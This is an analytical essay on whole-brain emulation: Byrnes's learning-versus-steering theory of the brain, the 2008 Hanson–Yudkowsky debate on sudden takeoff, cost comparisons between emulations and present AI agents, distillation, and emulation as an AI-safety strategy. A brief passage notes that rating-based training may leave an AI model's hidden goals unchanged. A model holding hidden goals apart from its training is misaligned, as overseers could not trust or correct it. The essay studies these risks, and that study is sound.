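In this theory, the cortex and a few other large structures run general learning algorithms. They start out knowing very little and build up a person's knowledge and skills. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, contain the innate drives, which make pain bad and food good when a person is hungry. Some of these drives concern other people, and Byrnes thinks friendship and morality develop from them.

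| | Learning parts | Steering parts |
|---|---|---|
| Main regions | Cortex, thalamus, striatum, cerebellum | Hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Organisation | Large-scale learning algorithms, fairly uniform across the cortex | A few thousand small groups of neurons with separate jobs |
| What a wiring map mainly shows | What one brain has learned | Circuits that people largely share |
| Result if understood first | AI developers get a powerful way to learn, with no recipe for kindness | Developers know how social motives work before they have the learning algorithm |

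Smigrodzki divided the brain in much the same way but dismissed the lower regions as unimportant for intelligence. Byrnes thinks they matter because an intelligent mind without them could want almost anything.

The theory predicts that scientists will understand the learning parts first unless research changes direction. A uniform algorithm is easier to work out than thousands of special cases, and researchers who are good at algorithms mostly study the cortex. Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten groups of steering neurons a year. If there are 3,000 groups, characterising them all at that rate would take 300 years.

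A connectome could speed this up by showing which groups are connected to which, so that laboratories know where to look. Byrnes expects it to reveal much less about the learning algorithm. A map of the cortex records the synapses at one moment, after years of learning, just as the billions of numbers in an open AI model are the result of training and don't include the program that trained it. Byrnes also doubts that mapping the rest of the cortex would add much, because thousands of studies have already examined its basic circuits.

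In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes a similar case to policymakers. It says that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. AI companies currently shape their models' behaviour partly by having people rate their answers. IFP argues that this may not change a model's hidden goals, and that the brain's reward circuits could be the basis for a better method.

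The fly results fit Byrnes's theory well, since models based on the fly's wiring predicted parts of its innate behaviour, and attempts to make such models learn have so far failed. The variety of cell types in the human midbrain and hindbrain also fits his picture of many special-purpose circuits.

But wiring may reveal less about the steering parts than Byrnes hopes. The hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides and hormones, which a connectome doesn't show and which the model fly lacked. Byrnes would like maps that also show the receptors for these chemicals, but he admits that a map won't by itself identify which cells produce compassion. Laboratories would still have to test candidate cells in animals, and human social drives might differ from an animal's in important ways.

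Byrnes's reassurance about learning also applies only to single snapshots. A team that wants its emulation to learn would have to find the update rules, probably by comparing scans from different stages of training. A project could start with the kind of map Byrnes supports and, in pursuing its own goal, discover what he wants to delay.

The order of discovery would affect emulated minds too. If researchers copied the cortex well but got the steering parts wrong, the emulation might be as clever as the original without the drives that made the original safe to be around. Byrnes suggests that such a mind might be worth running for a minute or so, to ask it what felt wrong. If researchers understood the steering parts first, they could copy people more faithfully, but those circuits also control loneliness, boredom and the wish for approval, which are some of the first things an employer might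 want to change. The knowledge Byrnes wants for designing safe AI would let employers make those changes much more precisely than they could by trial and error.

### What Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky expected in 2008

An earlier version of this dispute concerned how suddenly emulations would arrive and what would follow. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts in which they argued about it in 2008, with contributions from Shulman and others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected people to write an intelligent program before they emulated a brain, while Hanson expected emulations first.

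Hanson imagined dozens of groups attempting an emulation once the cost of a project with a 1% chance of success fell below $1 billion. The winner would first make its emulation accurate and then look for ways to make it cheaper. He thought the winner could hardly be much more than a year ahead of its rivals, because there would be few workable methods and information would leak. The economy would then settle into faster growth, with no single group in control.

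Shulman thought that a year might be enough. A project with the first affordable emulations could copy its own engineers and set the copies to improving the design. He described the process with three quantities: the stock of knowledge s, measured in researcher-years; the amount of hardware h; and the number of emulated researchers e that each unit of hardware can run. The stock then grows at the rate

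ds/dt = h × e(s)

Suppose e rises in proportion to s. A project with 1,000 researchers and 10,000 researcher-years of work behind it then doubles its knowledge in about seven years. If a government gives the project enough computers to run a million emulated researchers, the doubling time falls to two and a half days. If improvements become harder to find, so that e rises only with the square root of s, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, but ten doublings still take less than eight months.

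These numbers are only an illustration, and the equation favors Shulman's argument. It counts a million people working for a year as a million useful researcher-years, though many would duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments. Hanson objected that owning the first emulations gives a firm profits but no special ability to find the next improvement, since anyone with money can pay for research. Shulman answered that rivals would be paying for human researchers, who are slower and more expensive, and that governments would probably seize the technology before it reached an open market. Hanson's objection would be stronger if the leading firm sold or rented out its emulations early, because its rivals could then use them too.

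Yudkowsky disputed a different part of Hanson's scenario, the expectation that engineers could fairly easily make emulations several orders of magnitude cheaper. He compared this to emulating a whole bird and then making the emulation vastly more efficient without understanding flight. He argued that anyone who could do the same with a mind would understand intelligence well enough to write an AI, or at least to upgrade the emulation. Hanson answered that the first emulation would contain far more detail than it needed, so engineers could remove much of it.

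Hanson seems to be right about the first big savings in computation. For example, updating synapses only when spikes arrive requires no theory of thought. Yudkowsky's objection gets stronger once engineers have removed the obvious waste. They could still use distillation, training a smaller network to imitate the emulation, without understanding either one. But the smaller network would be an AI system that had learned from a person, so Yudkowsky would be right that efficient emulations lead quickly to other kinds of AI.

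Emulation might also arrive suddenly for reasons unrelated to competition. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, points out that most technologies improve smoothly because people design each version, whereas an emulation would copy a finished design. It compares this to living next door to an advanced civilisation that keeps its technology locked up. Better lock-picks would bring no benefit for years, until one opened the lock and gave access to all the technology at once.

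Fly and mouse emulations should give some warning, since they need most of the same methods. The amount of warning also depends on which technology comes last. If computing power were the last obstacle, the first emulation would be slow and very expensive, and others would follow gradually as prices fell. But scanning and the update rules currently look like the last obstacles. By the time researchers solve them, computers may be cheap enough to run many copies immediately, as Hanson's economy requires.

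### How much AI owes to the brain

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw in 2008 how AI would develop. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky recalled telling someone that he was emphatically not using neural networks, and he complained that people wanted to build AI without understanding intelligence. The language models of 2025 and 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and their builders only partly understand how they work. Hanson was right, though, that AI would need to inherit a great deal of accumulated human knowledge, which it got from text rather than brain scans.

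Experts remained divided about emulation after the debate. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level AI. Whole-brain emulation was included by 46% of respondents at conferences on general AI, but by none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers.

Neuroscience supplied some of AI's oldest ideas. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognition network on the arrangement of cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. Later image-recognition networks kept much of that arrangement. In 2017 Demis Hassabis and colleagues reviewed several later ideas that AI took from neuroscience, including a method of training programs by replaying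 stored experiences, much as the hippocampus seems to do during rest.

Today's language models have borrowed very little from neuroscience since then. Most are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating text. Engineers train them by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains do anything similar. Building these models did not require a connectome or an accurate neuron model.

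Ideas now often travel from AI to neuroscience. In 2017 AI researchers found that programs learned better when they predicted the whole range of rewards they might receive instead of only the average. Three years later, Will Dabney and colleagues found signs of the same method in the dopamine neurons of mice. Jain and Lichtman expect AI to drive much of the coming progress in connectomics by simulating circuits and even changing what scientists mean by understanding a brain.

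*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far. It attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress, and argues that a project close to a full emulation would produce much more that AI could use. That could be true, since nobody has ever been close to one, but the main claim therefore rests on reasoning about future research, with almost no past cases to support it.

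Investors are already funding the search for the brain's algorithms, though it may not succeed. According to the article, the company Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". The article also lists Astera Neuro as a group that might find dangerous algorithms first. Because these projects don't need to copy anyone, they could stop as soon as they had a learning rule that worked on a computer, long before they knew enough to reproduce a person's memories.

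### Whether the warning still matters

Several commenters on the article think leaks from brain research no longer matter, since AI companies keep producing more capable systems without them. The author replies that people who want emulations for safety hope an emulated person could do something important that AI can't, such as safely increase its own intelligence. If an emulation could do this, the ability must exist in software before the emulation is finished, and an AI company could take it. If AI already has the ability, the emulation isn't needed.

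The prospect that partial brain models would produce AI first is a strong objection to pursuing emulations for their abilities, but a weaker one to pursuing them mainly because they would be trustworthy. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents emulation as a way to run AI safety researchers faster, and the appeal is that everyone would know roughly what sort of mind they were getting. An AI company could not gain that advantage by copying part of the cortex. However, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* doubts that emulations would be obviously more trustworthy than AI, and using machine learning to fill gaps in the emulations would make them less trustworthy.

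Brains probably still do something AI developers would like to copy. An English-speaking child encounters fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 100,000 times as much text. Part of the gap may come from what children see and do, and part from what evolution built in. If the rest comes from a better learning algorithm, a company that discovered that algorithm could train models on far less data, or get much more out of the data it has.

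Timing makes the warning less urgent. Byrnes imagines a rough human connectome around 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short. By then AI systems will very probably be doing much of the neuroscience, and a partial brain model would add little to their abilities. The schedule is also a problem for Byrnes, because a map of the steering circuits would come too late to guide the first very capable AI systems. He thinks the work could still help later researchers, since it takes many years and someone has to start it.

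The warning matters most if governments stop or greatly slow AI development. A brain emulation project would then be one of the few legal ways to discover new learning algorithms, and each published result would make the pause harder to maintain. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that early funding for emulation would also be valuable mainly in a narrow scenario where a global moratorium gives the technology time to mature and emulations then greatly reduce the danger from AI. One commenter on the article would fund emulation heavily after such a ban, starting with flies and mice and comparing each emulation with the living animal. The author replied that this would still be AI research.

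## What an emulated worker would cost beside present-day AI

Hanson's economy depends on demand for emulated workers. In *The Age of Em* he assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, so emulations would stay in high demand for a long time. He based this on AI's slow progress. When he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in 20 years, they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries, and he expected cheap emulations within about one century.

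### AI arrived first

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), it moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

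Research inside AI companies is messier than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), although researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model. Hanson expected employers to copy people far more exceptional than a mid-career engineer, so the poll doesn't show that AI could match his ems.

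AI remains weaker than people at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful, and that models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the September model. Some of them said they developed ideas for its November successor by talking with the company's coding assistant, and one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

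Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the lowest estimates of what AI can do. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. He may well be right about the forecasts, but Hanson's premise would hold only if AI progress nearly stopped. If the 16-minute figure doubled just once a year, it would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, in about 13 years. Schons doesn't expect even a generic human emulation until the late 2040s.

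AI may also be speeding up its own development. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI-assisted research. He also cites two economists who think higher spending explains much of the change. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

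Hanson's premise that emulations would arrive before AI got halfway to human ability has failed. "Halfway" was never a precise mark, but AI now does nearly half of the tasks OpenAI's researchers give it that would take an afternoon, while a human emulation is still decades away. Ems would have to find work in an economy already full of capable AI.

### Forty thousand dollars an hour

An hour of emulated thought costs

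C = n × p / v

where n is the number of chips, p is the hourly price of each chip and v is the emulation's speed relative to a person's. Memory largely determines n, and 20,000 H100s is a reasonable central figure. At a cloud price of $2 an hour each, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour. A senior professional costs about $200. If the same chips can run the emulation at five times human speed, roughly the most that current hardware might allow, an hour of its thought costs $8,000.

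The figure of 20,000 chips assumes that engineers store numbers less precisely and delete many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested that much pruning on a detailed brain model. Keeping all the synapses, along with the records each one needs for learning, could take 40,000 chips, while heavier pruning might reduce the number to 10,000.

| Assumptions | Chips | Price per chip-hour | Speed | Cost per hour of thought | Multiple of a $200 worker |
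|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything unfavourable | 40,000 | $4 | Human | $160,000 | 800 |
| Central case | 20,000 | $2 | Human | $40,000 | 200 |
| Central case, run fast | 20,000 | $2 | 5 times human | $8,000 | 40 |
| Everything favourable | 10,000 | $1 | 5 times human | $2,000 | 10 |
| Free chips, electricity only | 20,000 | 5.6 cents | 5 times human | $220 | 1.1 |

The last row assumes that each chip draws 700 watts and that electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even if the chips were free, the emulation would cost slightly more than the professional.

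Buying the chips instead of renting them wouldn't lower the cost much. An H100 that costs $30,000 and lasts four years costs 86 cents an hour, before electricity, buildings, networking or staff. Newer chips would lower the cost a little because each has more memory. About 5,600 Blackwell Ultras have as much fast memory as 20,000 H100s, and at $5 an hour each they would cost $28,000 an hour.

An earlier estimate was far higher, at about $30 billion for one upload. A commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* multiplied the computing needs of GPT-4, a 2023 language model, by guesses for the brain's extra synapses, continuous learning and data traffic. This gave 1.2 million A100s, the H100's predecessor. The commenter thought an office of 10 or even 100 people would be better value. Most of the difference from the central case comes from assumptions about how efficiently the work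 could be divided among the chips.

Emulations may not always cost more than human workers. If the price of memory and computing halves every two and a half years, it will fall 200-fold in about 19 years, and an emulation would cost no more than a professional by the mid-2040s, about when Schons thinks someone might build one. Wages as low as those in Hanson's economy would take much longer. Running an emulation all year at $40,000 an hour costs $350 million, and at the same rate of decline, that would take about 44 years to reach the $2,000 a year assumed for the contract lawyer.

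### The same chips running AI

Cheaper chips also make AI cheaper, so waiting for chip prices to fall won't close that gap. The hardware for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model that occupies 8 to 16 H100s, and each copy can usually serve several users at once. If future models need 100 chips each, the same hardware could still run 200 copies.

OpenAI's spending gives a rough price for AI labour. Infobae reports that an average researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent working days per calendar day. If both figures describe the same typical researcher, an agent's working day costs about $420. Eight hours of an emulated person's work would cost $64,000 to $320,000, or 150 to 760 times as much. An agent may produce much less in a day than a person, but even at a tenth of the output, the emulation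 would cost at least 15 times as much for the same work.

People still beat AI at some research, but an employer dissatisfied with AI would do better to hire a living person than to run an emulation. METR (2026) proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human deliver the same improvement for the same money. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives their horizons as between $0 and $3,300. People needed roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, to make training 1% faster. An emulation working the same 16 hours would cost $128,000 to $640,000. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain, and newer models have since appeared.

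The supply of chips is also limited. The compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. That may be slightly high, since Epoch AI counted about 15 million at the end of 2025, when the forecast had expected 18 million. Even all 40 million would run only 2,000 emulated people. One per cent of them could run either 20 emulated people or 25,000 to 50,000 copies of a leading AI model. Running Hanson's billions of emulated workers would require either far more hardware or a kind of emulation that needs much less computing power.

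### Distilling a person

Distillation is the most promising way to cut the cost. Engineers would run the full emulation and train a smaller network to produce the same outputs. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks. About 15 H100s can do that, for $30 an hour. At that price, ems would undercut professionals and might compete with today's AI agents. But his estimate covers only the computing a suitable program would need, and doesn't show that anyone could find such a program by imitating a particular person.

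The simplest method is to train the student on the whole emulation's behaviour. The student receives what the emulated person sees and hears, and learns to speak and act as that person does. This provides little information for the money, because speech conveys only about 39 bits a second, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues.

Signals inside the brain carry much more information. Suppose a region sends its output through a million neurons, each firing once a second on average, and the student has to predict every spike to the nearest millisecond. Each neuron has a 0.1% chance of firing in any millisecond, so its spikes carry about 11 bits a second, or 11 million for the region. Real neurons partly duplicate one another, so the useful amount is smaller, but it would still be far more than speech provides. This matters because every hour of the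 teacher's time is expensive.

Training region by region would also let different teams train different regions at once and see which student had gone wrong. But the method works best if the brain divides cleanly into regions, which researchers dispute. The finished students would also have to remain stable once they fed signals to one another.

The next few seconds of someone's behaviour are probably the easiest to copy. Engineers can restore the teacher to thousands of saved states, run it briefly from each and collect the results. Behaviour over months is much harder. How a woman's opinions change after a bereavement depends on what she did and thought in the meantime, so a single training example takes months of emulated life. At five times human speed, six months would take five weeks and cost $35 million. A hundred such examples would cost $3.5 billion, and running them all at once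 would occupy two million chips. If emulations are conscious, this means putting a hundred copies of someone through six months each to produce training data.

Distillation changes the mind even if nobody intends it to, because the student learns only what the training rewards. If a firm trains a student to copy an emulated lawyer and scores it on drafting contracts, nothing in the training preserves her memories of her mother. The student may also lose rare behaviour. The lawyer might refuse an order once in her career, and millions of ordinary working moments may contain no example of her refusing. The student could then match her almost perfectly in tests and still obey an order she would refuse.

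Some researchers have considered skipping emulation and training a large network to predict recorded brain activity instead of words. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought this would be slightly better than training on words, because brain activity reveals more about the process that produces a person's behaviour. But the network might still behave wrongly in unfamiliar situations, and Lisa Thiergart worried that it would be powerful but not reliably human. An emulation built from measurements of what causes behaviour would need to extrapolate less, though distilling it would lose some of that advantage.

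### What people would still pay for

Since AI would do most work more cheaply, lasting demand for emulations has to come from people who want a human mind in particular.

Someone who is dying may want to continue as an emulation, and cheaper AI would be no substitute. The running cost is less of an obstacle for this person, who can wait for computing to get cheaper. A finished model of about two petabytes would fit on roughly $40,000 worth of ordinary hard drives, at $20 a terabyte, and the person's heirs could start it once they could afford to run it. Distillation would be of little use, since a copy that kept the person's professional skills but had the wrong memories would defeat the purpose. It would be harder to establish that the scan had captured everything while the emulation was still too expensive to run.

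Medical researchers could test a treatment on an emulated brain and compare it with an untreated copy. A six-week trial on 16 pairs of copies would take about 32,000 hours of emulation. At $40,000 an hour, that is $1.3 billion, more than nearly any real drug trial costs. Schons estimates that a mouse with simple neurons would need 20 chips, which would bring the cost of the same trial down to about $1.3 million. Researchers would therefore probably use emulated mice, or single regions of the human brain, long before they used whole emulated people. They would learn much less from either about how a drug changes someone's thoughts.

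Philosophers and AI developers might want a working example of human values to study. An emulated person could answer the same moral question a hundred times from the same saved state, with only one condition varied, which no living person can do. However, researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains, and language models have already learned a great deal about human values from text. One emulation would also represent only one person. The most ambitious version of this idea, in which emulated people reflect for centuries on what humanity should want, depends on the long-term behaviour that is hardest to reproduce and check.

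### Emulation as a safer path

AI safety is the use with the most committed supporters. They would run emulated safety researchers at high speed instead of slowing AI down. They also expect to trust such minds more than an AI model, and one participant in the discussion of davidad's plan pointed out that people recognise the signs when something is seriously wrong with a human mind. The danger is that an emulation could be only "humanish", behaving like a person while working differently. Researchers could test for this by checking whether its responses have the same internal causes as those of a living brain. This is an advantage over AI models, which have no biological original for comparison.

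Trusted emulated researchers would still be expensive. A hundred of them running at five times human speed would need two million chips and cost $4 million an hour. Five hundred living researchers could do the same 500 hours of work for about $100,000. The emulations would be worth the extra money only for work that must be done one step at a time, because they could fit five years of thought into one. Experiments that depend on the outside world would still take as long as they do now.

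Supporters also disagree about whether more time would be enough for safety researchers to succeed. One commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* guessed that even with a hundred years, unenhanced researchers would settle on a plausible but wrong solution that killed everyone. Another thought a century would probably be enough if the problem can be solved at all. Davidad wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He didn't think uploading would save the world even if this were solved, which was partly why he had stopped pursuing it.

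The commenter who doubted unenhanced researchers put more hope in upgrading them. An operator could start with a faithful emulation of a decent person, make a small change, such as slightly enlarging its working memory, and run the altered and unaltered copies side by side. If the unaltered copy approved of the altered copy's behaviour, the operator would keep the change and repeat the process. Each step would be small and reversible, and the result might be a mind that was far more capable than any human but still had human values.

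Small changes can add up without anyone noticing. Suppose each upgrade shifts some value, such as concern for strangers, by 1%, too little for a test to detect. If the shifts are random, fifty upgrades move the value by about 7% on average. If every shift is an increase, the value rises by 64% (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64). Choosing upgrades for better performance could easily push a value in one direction. The original person could judge every version instead of only the first, but might not understand what the later versions were doing. Ordinary drugs can change personality without making anyone much cleverer, so a large increase in intelligence seems likely to change it more.

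Competition is an even bigger obstacle. By the time anyone could start enhancing an emulation, AI would already be more capable and easier to improve, so every AI developer would have to hold back while the emulation caught up. That would take a worldwide ban, and the emulation would have to be ready before the ban collapsed.

Funding the work now would help only if it closed that gap. Suppose a ban begins, emulation would take another T months, and the ban has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. Spending that brings emulation forward by a short time Δ makes the difference with probability

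P ≈ h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is highest when h = 1/T, meaning that the ban lasts on average as long as the work takes. With T at 12 months, P is at most 0.9% for a gain of nine days and about 10% for a gain of three months. Early funding would therefore have to go to work that advanced AI couldn't redo in a few days. Because AI can't make animals age faster, long studies of how their brains change as they learn are a good candidate.
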